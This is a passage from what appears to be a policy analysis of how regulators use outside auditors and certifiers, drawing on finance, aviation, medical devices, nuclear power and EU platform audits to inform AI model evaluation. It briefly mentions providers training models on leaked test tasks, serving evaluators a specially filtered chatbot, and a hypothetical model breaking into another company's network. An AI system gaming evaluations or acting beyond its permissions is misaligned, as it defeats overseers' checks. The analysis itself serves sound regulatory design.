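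Unlawful disclosure and using information in breach of the regulations are both crimes under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, with maximum prison sentences of two years and three months respectively. Someone who took all reasonable precautions has a defence. The ban on disclosure also exempts the information from freedom of information requests. This exemption is absolute under British law, so when the FCA relied on it to refuse a request in 2026, officials did not have to weigh the public interest.

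British law mainly controls who may receive the information and for which public function, while Article 75a(8) of the AI Act limits its use to that Act. In the chatbot company example, test records showed that an employee had threatened to publish a nude image of a colleague. The British rules would allow the regulator to give these records to the police through the gateway for criminal investigations, but it is unclear whether the AI Office could do so under the AI Act. The records also contained an email that was evidence of a price agreement. If the British regulations listed the competition authority and its function, that authority could receive the email itself instead of having to start from a tip-off.

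Section 348 does little to restrict reuse within a regulator. An FCA team working on consumer complaints could read a report that another team had ordered on money laundering. English courts have held that authorities may use information they compel people to provide only for the purposes for which Parliament gave them that power, but the purposes of financial regulation are broad.

Gateways let officials know in advance whether they may share something. But the list of recipients can grow long, and a company may not know who will end up holding its secrets. This matters more for AI than for banking, because a leaked hacking method can help attackers immediately. A gateway for AI test results should therefore specify the kind of information as well as the recipient.

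### Ofcom's version for online services

Parliament gave a similar power to Ofcom, the communications regulator, in section 104 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*. Ofcom can get a report from a skilled person to help it assess a possible breach by an online service, or understand the risk of a breach and how to reduce it. It must consider the report necessary for one of these purposes, a stricter condition than the one in section 166.

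The rest follows the financial model closely. Ofcom can appoint the person itself or require the company to appoint someone Ofcom has nominated or approved. In either case the company pays, and the company and its contractors must assist the person appointed.

Ofcom must appoint an outside expert in one situation, when it plans to order a service to use particular technology to find terrorist content or child sexual abuse material. Section 121 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* allows these orders, which could mean scanning private messages. Section 122 requires Ofcom to obtain advice from a skilled person it has appointed before issuing one, so the company cannot choose the expert. A similar rule for AI could require an outside report before a regulator took a model off the market, with an exception for emergencies.

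Ofcom does not appear to have published a skilled person's report under section 104 of the Online Safety Act, so there is little evidence yet of how well the financial model works for technology companies. Ofcom's power to obtain such reports shows only that legislators thought the model suitable. Ofcom has said that the Act covers some chatbots, so a review of an AI product is possible.

### Germany's special audits and the Wirecard failure

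Section 44 of Germany's Banking Act lets BaFin, the financial regulator, audit a bank at any time without a particular reason. BaFin often has the central bank or an accounting firm do the work, and can charge the bank for it. The people it sends may enter and inspect the bank's premises during business hours, a right that an expert appointed under Article 75a(7) of the AI Act probably lacks. Section 9 of the Banking Act forbids BaFin's outside reviewers to disclose or exploit the bank's secrets without authority.

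BaFin had these powers over the banking subsidiary of Wirecard, a payments company in Germany's main share index. But it classed the parent as a technology company and did not supervise the whole group as a financial business. Investors and officials relied heavily on EY, the accounting firm that Wirecard had hired and paid for about ten years to audit the group's accounts.

Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion, supposedly in Philippine bank accounts, probably did not exist. EY, its auditor, had approved its financial statements for years. For part of that time, EY reportedly accepted documents from a trustee as proof of large cash balances without confirming them directly with the bank.

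Journalists had been raising doubts about Wirecard for years. When the *Financial Times* reported suspected accounting fraud at the company's Singapore office in early 2019, BaFin banned investors for two months from betting against the shares and filed a criminal complaint against journalists. It also asked a private body, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel, to examine the accounts. The panel assigned the work mainly to one person, and BaFin later said the law had not allowed it to take over while the panel was still working.

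A special audit by KPMG, another large accounting firm, got further. Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG in October 2019. In April 2020, KPMG reported that it could not verify a large part of the company's revenue because Wirecard and its business partners had not supplied the evidence. KPMG was right to report this, but it had no power to make them supply it. EY later refused to approve the 2019 accounts after the Philippine banks said that the documents about the missing money were false.

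The affair is strong evidence against treating an auditor's signature as a substitute for supervision. It is much weaker evidence against special audits ordered by a regulator, because BaFin's banking powers did not cover most of the group. The equivalent mistake in AI would be accepting a provider's table of test results without repeating any of the tests or checking the original logs.

Germany has since given BaFin direct power to examine listed companies' accounts and no longer lets one firm audit the same listed company for more than ten years. In 2023 the German audit oversight body fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest clients for two years.

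### The American audit board and the KPMG leak

The United States reformed company audits after the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001. In 2000 Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, so Andersen could have lost more than the audit fee by being strict. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 still let companies hire and pay their auditors, but it gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors and banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

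The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors. The board visits firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others at least every three years. Its inspectors select some audits and check whether the evidence supported the auditor's opinion. The board publishes serious faults in individual audits, but keeps criticism of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm corrects the problems within 12 months. California's new AI auditor law does not provide for such routine inspections.

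An inspection is less useful if the auditor knows which files the inspectors will open. In 2015 Brian Sweet left the board to join KPMG and took confidential lists of the KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect. Cynthia Holder, another inspector, later joined him there. Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the board and wanted a job at KPMG, leaked further lists. KPMG staff used the lists to recheck some of the selected audits before the inspectors arrived. The scheme came to light in 2017 after a KPMG partner reported it.

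Prosecutors charged six people. Four pleaded guilty, and in 2019 a jury convicted Wada and David Middendorf, a senior KPMG partner, of wire fraud. KPMG paid $50 million to settle a case with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. The case also covered cheating on staff training exams.

The courts later vacated the convictions of Wada and Middendorf. Wire fraud requires taking property, and in December 2022 a federal appeals court held in another case, *Blaszczak*, that a government agency's confidential plans were not property for this purpose. Prosecutors then accepted that the two convictions could not stand.

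The case shows why a specific offence of disclosing or misusing supervisory information is useful. Section 348 and its penalties apply whether or not the information counts as property. The EU's AI Act sets no comparable penalty for appointed experts.

A leak of the AI Office's test tasks could do more damage than the leak of the KPMG lists did, because a provider could train its model to pass the tests. The limit in Article 75a(8) would help little because it covers information the AI Office collects from companies, not tasks the office writes itself. Officials could reduce the risk by giving each expert only the tasks she needs and withholding some until the day of the test.

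### Showing a regulator a lawyer's advice

A further protection makes it easier for American banks to be open with supervisors. A company that shows its lawyers' confidential advice to an authority normally risks losing the right to withhold it from people who sue the company. Since 2006 a federal law has let banks give such privileged material to their supervisors without losing the privilege against anyone else. If a bank's lawyers write a memo concluding that the bank overcharged 10,000 customers, the bank can show it to its supervisor and still withhold it from those customers in court, although they can demand the payment records on which it was based.

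The bank examination privilege is separate and belongs to the supervisor. It protects officials' opinions and recommendations from disclosure in lawsuits, but generally not the facts they relied on. A court can override it for a good enough reason. Without the privilege, examiners might soften their written criticism of a bank for fear that shareholders would later quote it in court. Britain protects legal advice more directly, because the FCA cannot compel a firm to hand over legally privileged documents.

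A similar problem could arise with an AI incident. If a model broke into another company's network, the developer's lawyers might write the most candid account of what went wrong. The developer might want to show it to the AI Office, but if it did, the victim could argue in an American court that the developer had given up its privilege. A European law could not prevent this, because the American court would apply its own rules on waiver. Congress could extend the banking rule to AI developers, preferably without protecting the underlying logs and test results.

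### What AI regulators could borrow

Much of the financial model depends on legal powers and contract terms that would also work for AI. A regulator can set an evaluator's questions, approve or reject the evaluator, and require them to speak freely with it even when the company pays. It can also require suppliers to help and make misuse of confidential information a crime. Illinois could considerably improve its planned audits by requiring that the state approve the auditor and that the authorities receive the full report.

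Other parts depend on an established profession. Eleven firms carried out the FCA's 31 reviews, so the FCA had several candidates to choose from. Accountants share standards for when to record revenue, and they can lose their licence for serious misconduct. AI evaluators have no shared standards for how many attempts a model should get at a hacking task or which tools it should have, so two competent teams could test the same model and reach different conclusions without either breaking a professional rule.

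For AI, the regulator therefore has to specify the test in more detail than the FCA specifies a review, or employ people who can judge the evaluator's choices. It is also safer for the regulator to start by appointing the evaluator itself, although British regulators seldom do this. Letting the firm choose works reasonably well when the regulator can reject a weak candidate and expect a better one. But there are only a handful of qualified AI evaluators, and many already work for the developers, so the AI Office might have to accept whomever the company proposed.

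## Outside certifiers in aviation, medical devices and nuclear power

A skilled person who reviews a British bank reports to officials, who decide what to do. Regulators of aircraft, medical devices and nuclear reactors also rely on outsiders, but they delegate different parts of the work: gathering evidence, judging whether it meets the rules, or deciding whether a product may go into use. American nuclear officials do the judging and deciding themselves, while EU medical device law gives both tasks to private certifiers. American aviation law falls between the two and lets the manufacturer's own employees do much of the judging.

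### How aircraft makers check their own designs

Before a new type of aircraft can carry passengers, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve its design with a type certificate. Each aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate. Congress lets the FAA delegate much of the work for both certificates. Since 2005 the FAA has done this partly through Organization Designation Authorization, in which a manufacturer sets up a unit of its own employees to act for the agency.

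Suppose a manufacturer redesigns a cargo door. Its engineers test the door under load and write up the results. A member of the unit, who works for the same company, checks the results against the FAA's standards and approves them on the agency's behalf. The FAA reviews the unit's work, focusing on the greater risks, and issues the type certificate itself. It can let the unit issue certificates for individual aircraft.

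*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes this system. The FAA delegates certification work to manufacturers because it has too few engineers to check everything and the manufacturers' engineers know the product best. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. The FAA intended to delegate the review of well-understood or low-risk designs and keep new and safety-critical ones for its own engineers.

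### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, new flight control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two.

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before approving the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The House committee's staff found several cases in which members of Boeing's unit knew of important safety problems but did not tell the FAA, because no rule required them to. Some had raised the problems inside Boeing. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the members said they had experienced undue pressure.

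The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, reported in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. That is more worrying than a breach would have been, because it means the process itself could let a dangerous design through. FAA engineers did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The watchdog also found that the FAA's guidance did not adequately cover new technology in existing models. The MAX was the twelfth variant of an aircraft the FAA had first approved in 1967. By June 2026 the FAA had still not completed the watchdog's recommendation to update its rule on changed products.

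The House report came from one party's staff, but the watchdog separately concluded that the system did not make Boeing's unit independent enough. A regulator can also give in to a company on decisions it has not delegated. The House staff found that senior FAA managers had overruled the agency's own specialists on the MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for the Boeing 787.

### The 2020 law and Boeing's return

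Congress passed the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each member of a manufacturer's certification unit and appoint safety advisers to work with them, according to the House committee's summary in AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”*. Under *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, a manufacturer may use a new member for up to 30 days while the FAA considers the application, but only if the manufacturer has systems to keep that person's findings reliable.

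The Act makes it unlawful to put undue pressure on unit members or give them conflicting work. It also repeals two 2018 provisions that directed the FAA to speed up certification, partly by making full use of delegation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*.

The FAA must now also check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates a safety finding about a critical system, unless the task is routine. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to an MCAS failure within about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator. The equivalent for AI would be that officials check a provider's assumptions about how users will behave before letting anyone else judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

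The Act also required an outside review of manufacturers' units. The FAA appointed a panel in January 2023, and it reported in February 2024 (FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office* page). The panel found that Boeing had reorganised its unit in ways that made retaliation harder, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough decisions. An employer's control over certifiers' pay makes a law against pressuring them hard to enforce.

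The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the agency issued them in alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) said production quality over eight months had been comparable in Boeing's weeks and its own, and from 20 July 2026 it let Boeing issue the certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft again. Airways (2026) pointed out that Boeing is certifying individual aircraft, not approving their designs.

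Few regulators have compared a company's checks with their own in this way. The comparison has limits, since Boeing presumably knew who was doing the checks each week, and being able to find a badly fitted part doesn't prove good judgement about a new design.

Delegating the certificates may even improve supervision. The FAA (2025) argued that it would free inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because Boeing workers had left out four bolts. At the time, the FAA issued every MAX's airworthiness certificate itself, but the official who signed it at the end could not see behind the panel. An inspector watching the assembly might have noticed that the bolts were missing.

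### Notified bodies and the PIP implants

Under EU medical device law, a private organization called a notified body can decide whether a device reaches patients. Manufacturers may declare for themselves that a simple bandage complies, but a pacemaker needs a certificate from a notified body. The body examines the design file and the manufacturer's quality system, and refuses the certificate if they do not meet the rules.

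A firm that wants to become a notified body applies to the authority in its own country. Under the Medical Devices Regulation of 2017, a joint team with experts from the Commission and other member states also examines the applicant. After designation, the national authority must monitor the body and inspect it at least once a year.

The manufacturer chooses a body from those designated for its type of device and pays the fee. It may not apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment. If it withdraws its application before a decision, the body must inform the others. These rules make it harder to shop around for a lenient certifier, although the manufacturer still chooses which body to try first.

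The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) showed how outside certification can fail. It sold silicone breast implants to several hundred thousand women around the world. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved PIP's quality system. PIP filled many of the implants with cheaper industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel, and hid the evidence when TÜV's auditors visited. French officials discovered the fraud during an inspection in March 2010. In 2013 a French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

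Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, sued TÜV for €40,000. TÜV had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and had never examined the company's business records or tested the implants. Schmitt argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown TÜV that PIP was not using the approved gel.

In February 2017, the Court of Justice held in *Schmitt* (C-219/15) that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies work to protect patients, and that national law governs when a negligent body must pay compensation.

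Schmitt lost her case in Germany later that year because TÜV had no reason to investigate further. In 2021 a Paris appeals court found TÜV negligent in a case brought by other women. A patient's chance of compensation therefore depended partly on the country where she sued.

EU institutions changed the rules that had let TÜV announce every visit. In 2013 the Commission recommended unannounced audits at least once every three years. The 2017 regulation requires notified bodies to carry them out at least once every five years and to test samples from the production line or finished stock. Under these rules, an auditor at PIP could have taken an implant from the line and compared its gel with the approved formula.

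An AI provider could deceive an evaluator in a similar way, by giving her a more carefully filtered version of a chatbot than its customers use. The AI Office could check for this by repeating some of her tests through an ordinary customer account, without warning the provider.

### Second calculations for nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) delegates much less. A company that wants to build a reactor must show that the design is safe. NRC staff review the company's calculations and, for new or difficult questions, may commission a second calculation, called a confirmatory analysis. They often turn to the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Sandia National Laboratories, for example, develops the MELCOR software, which the NRC uses to simulate severe accidents.

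Suppose a reactor loses its cooling water. Under NRC rules for conventional reactors, the metal tubes around the fuel must stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). The applicant calculates a peak of 1,900°F, while a laboratory modeling the same accident with different software gets 2,050°F. Both results are below the limit, but the gap suggests that at least one model omits something. NRC staff ask the applicant to explain the difference and can demand more experiments or a lower operating power.

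The laboratory gives the NRC evidence and technical opinion, and the NRC decides on the licence. The applicant normally reimburses the NRC for the laboratory's work, but the NRC assigns the work and receives the results.

The laboratories can have conflicts of interest. Some also work with reactor companies, and the Department of Energy, which owns the laboratories, promotes nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Act requires prospective contractors to disclose relationships that could affect their impartiality, and the NRC normally has to avoid or mitigate any conflict. Since 2005 it has been able to hire a Department of Energy laboratory despite a conflict it cannot mitigate, if it can justify the choice. The exception exists because sometimes only one laboratory has the right people or equipment. The EU's AI Act has no such exception for experts who evaluate models.

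The NRC has a set procedure for proprietary data. The applicant marks the passages it wants kept secret, explains in a sworn statement why disclosure would harm it, and normally supplies a public version. NRC officials decide whether to accept the claim, and they can show the full document to contractors who have signed a protective agreement. The NRC also publishes its staff's safety evaluation, usually without the secret passages, so the public can follow most of the reasoning behind a licence. The European Commission has no such duty to publish its evaluations of AI models.

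This arrangement is the closest of the three to a model evaluation under Article 92(2) of the AI Act, because in both cases the authority still makes the decision. But the NRC has more than 2,000 employees, many of whom could run the calculations themselves. The AI Office's safety unit has about 40, so its officials would find it much harder to notice a mistake in an expert's work.

### Notified bodies under the amended AI Act

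The AI Act uses notified bodies for some high-risk AI systems, and Article 75(1e) creates a special version of this arrangement for systems that the AI Office supervises. Suppose a company wants to sell call centres a system that detects anger in callers' voices and runs on the company's own general-purpose model. Emotion recognition is on the Act's high-risk list. If the company has fully applied the official technical standards, it can assess the system itself. Otherwise it needs an outside assessment before selling the system. These rules apply from 2 December 2027.

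The company applies to the Commission, which must have a notified body examine the system on its behalf. The company pays the body directly. The Act's text, as published by the Future of Life Institute, strongly implies that the Commission chooses the body, since the Commission "shall entrust" the work to it. Under the Act's ordinary procedure, the provider chooses. Having the Commission choose could weaken the commercial tie between the body and the company, because the body would not need to please the company to get its next assignment. But the Act does not forbid the Commission to accept a body the company suggests.

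The Commission can immediately withdraw the task from a body that performs badly, a power similar to the one the FAA used against Boeing in 2019. But the FAA could replace Boeing's certifiers with its own inspectors, while the Commission would need to find another notified body qualified for the same kind of system. If only one or two exist, the Commission may hesitate to dismiss one. The law could solve this by letting the AI Office do an assessment itself in an emergency. The Act offers a precedent, since a public authority acts as the notified body for systems intended for police, immigration and asylum authorities, as Zenner (2024) notes.

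An expert appointed by the AI Office for an investigation under Article 75a(7) answers a particular question, such as how often a filter fails, and does not clear a product for sale. A notified body must reach a conclusion on every requirement. EU law limits how much discretion the Commission may delegate, so officials have reason to review the body's approval closely.

The same firm should not both certify a system and investigate it for the AI Office. If the firm had certified the call centre product and the AI Office later suspected that the product was worse at judging the voices of older callers, the firm would be investigating whether it had made a mistake. The independence requirement in Article 75a(7) gives the AI Office good reason to choose someone else.

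The limit on use in Article 75a(8) does not expressly cover a certification file, because certification falls under a different article, Article 75(1e). The Act's secrecy rules still bind notified bodies. If the AI Office later obtains the same file through an Article 75a request, the limit on use applies.

| | Who gathers evidence | Who judges it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft design, US | The manufacturer | Mostly the manufacturer's own unit, otherwise the FAA | The FAA |
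| New Boeing MAX or 787 aircraft, since July 2026 | Boeing, with FAA inspections | Boeing's unit | Boeing's unit |
| Higher-risk medical device, EU | The manufacturer and the notified body | The notified body | The notified body |
| Nuclear reactor, US | The applicant, the NRC and sometimes a laboratory | The NRC | The NRC |
| AI system under Article 75(1e) | The provider and the notified body | The notified body, for the Commission | Probably the notified body, for the Commission |
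| AI system under investigation | The AI Office and its experts | The AI Office, with expert advice | The AI Office |

AI in medical devices is still assessed through the medical device system. Until late January 2028, notified bodies designated under device law may assess the AI in those devices without a separate designation under the AI Act, if national authorities have checked their independence and AI expertise. After that, they need their own designation under the AI Act. They can apply for it together with a designation under device law, so one team examines both applications. The duties for AI in medical devices start only on 2 August 2028, so the temporary concession mainly helps manufacturers who want an early assessment.

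### Products that keep changing

A certifier of an aircraft or an implant examines a fixed design, and the manufacturer may not change an important part without going through approval again. By contrast, a chatbot's provider may change the filters and then, a month later, the underlying model. The AI Act requires a new assessment of a certified high-risk system after a "substantial modification", but a series of small updates might never count as substantial. A certificate for an emotion recognition system can last up to four years, and in that time the provider could replace most of the original product in small steps.

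Tests for AI are also less settled. An engineer can calculate the load at which a wing should break and then bend a real wing to check. An AI evaluator has no comparable theory for predicting how a model will respond to a request she has not tried. Her tasks also become outdated quickly, since a new model may solve all of them. European Union legislators acknowledged in the recitals to the 2026 amendments that both the technical standards for high-risk AI and the national arrangements for assessing conformity were late.

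One reply is that regulators in the older sectors also had to set rules before tests were settled. In 1970 and 1971, the US Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, ran small-scale experiments on emergency reactor cooling. Much of the emergency water escaped through the simulated break before reaching the core. Companies were already building large reactors that relied on such cooling. After long public hearings, the commission adopted rules at the end of 1973 that required companies to use deliberately pessimistic assumptions in their calculations. Research continued for years, and in 1988 the NRC allowed more realistic methods.

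The same problem still arises in aviation when the technology is new. The 787's lithium batteries caught fire in January 2013 despite certification, and the House report attributed the failure partly to weak FAA oversight. The MAX also weakens the contrast between fixed aircraft and changing AI models. Boeing added new software to an old design, much as an AI provider adds new tools to an existing model, and reviewers misjudged how the change would affect the whole aircraft.

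The reply is a persuasive argument for regulating AI before its tests are settled, but it gives little support to private certification at that stage. In the cooling dispute, public officials set cautious limits, paid for research and kept the authority to decide. The FAA's principle was to delegate well-understood work first, and the MAX shows the danger of abandoning it. A regulator could reasonably let an outside body certify that a chatbot tells users they are speaking to a machine, since two competent testers would probably agree on the result. Testers could easily disagree about whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, so officials should make that judgement themselves, with expert help.

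The nuclear example does not show how to write rules for a technology that changes quickly. The Atomic Energy Commission could spend two years on its cooling rules because the reactors they covered would run for decades, but a rule that names particular AI test tasks could be out of date before it takes effect. Regulators would do better to specify the testing procedure, such as the minimum number of attempts, the tools a model must have and the changes that require a new test, and let the tasks change with each model.

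## Who pays the auditor, and what difference it makes

Developers already hire many of the outsiders who test their models, and from 2028 Illinois will require the largest ones to hire an auditor. An auditor who earns her living from a company has a reason to please it, and how strong that reason is depends on what else she could lose.

### The auditor's incentive

Suppose an auditor cares only about money and has found something her client would rather hide. She does better by reporting it when

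*p × L > B*

Here *p* is the chance that someone catches a false report, *L* is what the auditor then loses (fines, other clients, perhaps her licence), and *B* is the business that an adverse report would cost her.

Say a testing firm earns €400,000 a year from an AI developer that would drop it after an unfavourable report. If anyone caught the firm lying, it would lose €2 million of other work, but the chance of that is 5%. The expected loss from lying is therefore €100,000, which is less than the €400,000 the firm would lose by reporting honestly. The table shows how three reforms could change the result. All the figures are illustrative.

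| Arrangement | *p* | *p × L* | *B* | Advantage of telling the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | 5% | €100,000 | €400,000 | −€300,000 |
| Random assignment, developer still pays | 5% | €100,000 | €150,000 | −€50,000 |
| Random assignment and central payment | 5% | €100,000 | €30,000 | €70,000 |
| Re-checks only | 25% | €500,000 | €400,000 | €100,000 |
| All three | 25% | €500,000 | €30,000 | €470,000 |

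With random assignment, an authority picks the auditor by lot, so the developer cannot replace her with someone more lenient. If the developer still pays her, it can haggle over the fee or delay it, which a fixed fee from a central fund would prevent. The last €30,000 stands for other services she may hope to sell to the developer. Re-checks, in which a second team repeats some of her work, raise *p* without changing *B*.

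Where the last column is positive, it also shows how large a bribe would make lying worthwhile. With the other two reforms but no re-checks, a secret payment of just over €70,000 would be enough. With all three in place, the developer would have to offer more than €470,000.

Even if each result has only a 20% chance of being re-checked, an auditor who falsifies ten results has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one of them re-checked.

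The formula leaves out honesty, carelessness and sincere bias. An auditor who works closely with a client may come to see things the client's way without noticing, and some psychologists think this makes real impartiality impossible. If they are right, changing the auditor's pay would achieve little.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how it matters who pays the auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit. The rules were strict on paper. An auditor could lose her certification for an inaccurate report and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. A plant that filed no report risked closure.

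But the plants chose and paid their auditors, and hardly anyone checked the results. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 small and medium-sized plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to have these audits. They randomly put 233 plants into the new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

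- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant
- engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later
- in the second year pay depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated the auditors' readings at some plants under the old system, without warning them. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

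Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (fine dust and soot), while the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors put 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they too reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from more honest auditors joining. The improvement also counts against the psychologists' more pessimistic view, although some false reporting remained.

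About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system were also polluting less than those in the old, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator, made most of the reductions. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 50% over. The average reduction also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, it fell by almost half.

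Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts together, so they could not tell which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But every auditor in the new system became eligible for it at once, so something else could have caused the jump. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have worked, and cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were likely enough. In the formula, a larger *L* makes little difference if *p* is close to zero.

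So the experiment does not show that it matters who pays the auditor. Under Gujarat's own reform, plants still pay but can no longer choose the auditor. Since 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software has assigned auditors at random across the state, and plants have paid a fixed cost. J-PAL, a research network to which the experimenters belong, also reports that the experiment cut emissions of air and water pollutants by 28%, but the published results do not show a clear fall in air pollution.

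The experiment has two other limits that matter for AI. It lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might have learned to collude with the people checking them. Around three in ten plants in each group also filed no audit report, and there are signs that especially dirty plants under the old system were among those that didn't file. Better incentives for auditors don't stop a company from skipping the audit.

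### Cars, factories and bonds

Most studies of other markets are observational, so they are weaker evidence of cause than a randomised experiment. They still help to show which features of a market make auditors lenient.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private facilities in New York State. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed a higher share of cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. In the formula, competition raises *B*, because a disappointed customer can easily go elsewhere. A larger market of AI auditors may therefore not improve quality. It would ease the shortage of skills, but it would also give a developer more chances to find a lenient auditor, unless somebody else chooses the auditor.

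Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions in factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. Factories that pay for their own audits may differ in other ways, but the result is consistent with auditors leaning toward the findings their client wants. Both payers were private companies, but the buyer had more reason to want violations found. An insurer that must cover the damage from a model's mistakes might similarly be a better client for an AI auditor than the developer is.

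Bond ratings come closest to isolating the effect of who pays. In 1974 Standard & Poor's stopped charging investors for its ratings and began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's already did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's ratings had been lower than Moody's before the change and rose to match them afterward, but only for bonds that promised higher fees or had weaker credit. The higher ratings were not necessarily wrong, but accuracy does not easily explain why they rose only where the agency had more to gain.

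### Audits of large platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for a yearly audit. For each obligation, the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Google (2025) describes the scheme in its report on implementing its auditor's recommendations.

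At first sight, the published reports suggest that auditors are not afraid to upset their clients. In the first round, in 2024, all 19 services except Wikipedia received at least one negative conclusion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. In the second round, 19 of the 21 services with published reports received a negative opinion.

KPMG (2026), which carries out some of these audits, reports much milder results. In its figures, negative opinions fell from 11% to 6% between the two rounds, and positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. These percentages apparently count each obligation separately, whereas one failed obligation can make a platform's overall result negative. The improvement could mean that platforms complied better or that auditors became more lenient, and nobody can tell which without independent re-checks like those in Gujarat.

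The critics are more concerned about which obligations the auditors failed to judge. The most important ones, in Articles 34 and 35, require platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks such as harm to public health or elections. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, found that X was the only platform to receive negative opinions on these in the first round. FTI Consulting audited X, while three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the 19 audits.

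X rejected FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, partly because the Commission was still investigating the same matters. It then replaced FTI with the accounting firm BDO, which gave no conclusion on the obligations under investigation. Of the 19 services, only X and AliExpress changed auditors between the rounds. X may have had other reasons for the change, and one case does not establish a pattern, but other auditors can see that X replaced the auditor that had been most critical.

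BDO was following guidance from an industry group to which the large accounting firms belong. The group advises auditors to withhold many opinions where the Commission is investigating, because the Commission may have evidence the auditors have not seen. For this reason, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions in its audit of Facebook. Holznagel (2025) replies in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that the law contains no such exception, and that an audit is especially useful where regulators suspect a breach. Albert thinks the auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

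An auditor can also decline to give an opinion, an option the simple formula leaves out because it allows only for telling the truth or lying. By declining, she keeps her client and cannot be caught in a false statement, so re-checks would not change her mind. A law on AI audits would need to limit the grounds on which an auditor may decline to reach a conclusion.

Holznagel also found that auditors often judged platforms by the platforms' own standards. EY's contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, ruled out opinions on legal interpretation. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post plainly illegal content, and Facebook defined "frequently" as seven or more violations in a year. EY reported the definition without asking whether seven was too many. In its audit of YouTube, EY gave no opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of the algorithms, even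 though auditors are supposed to be able to examine them.

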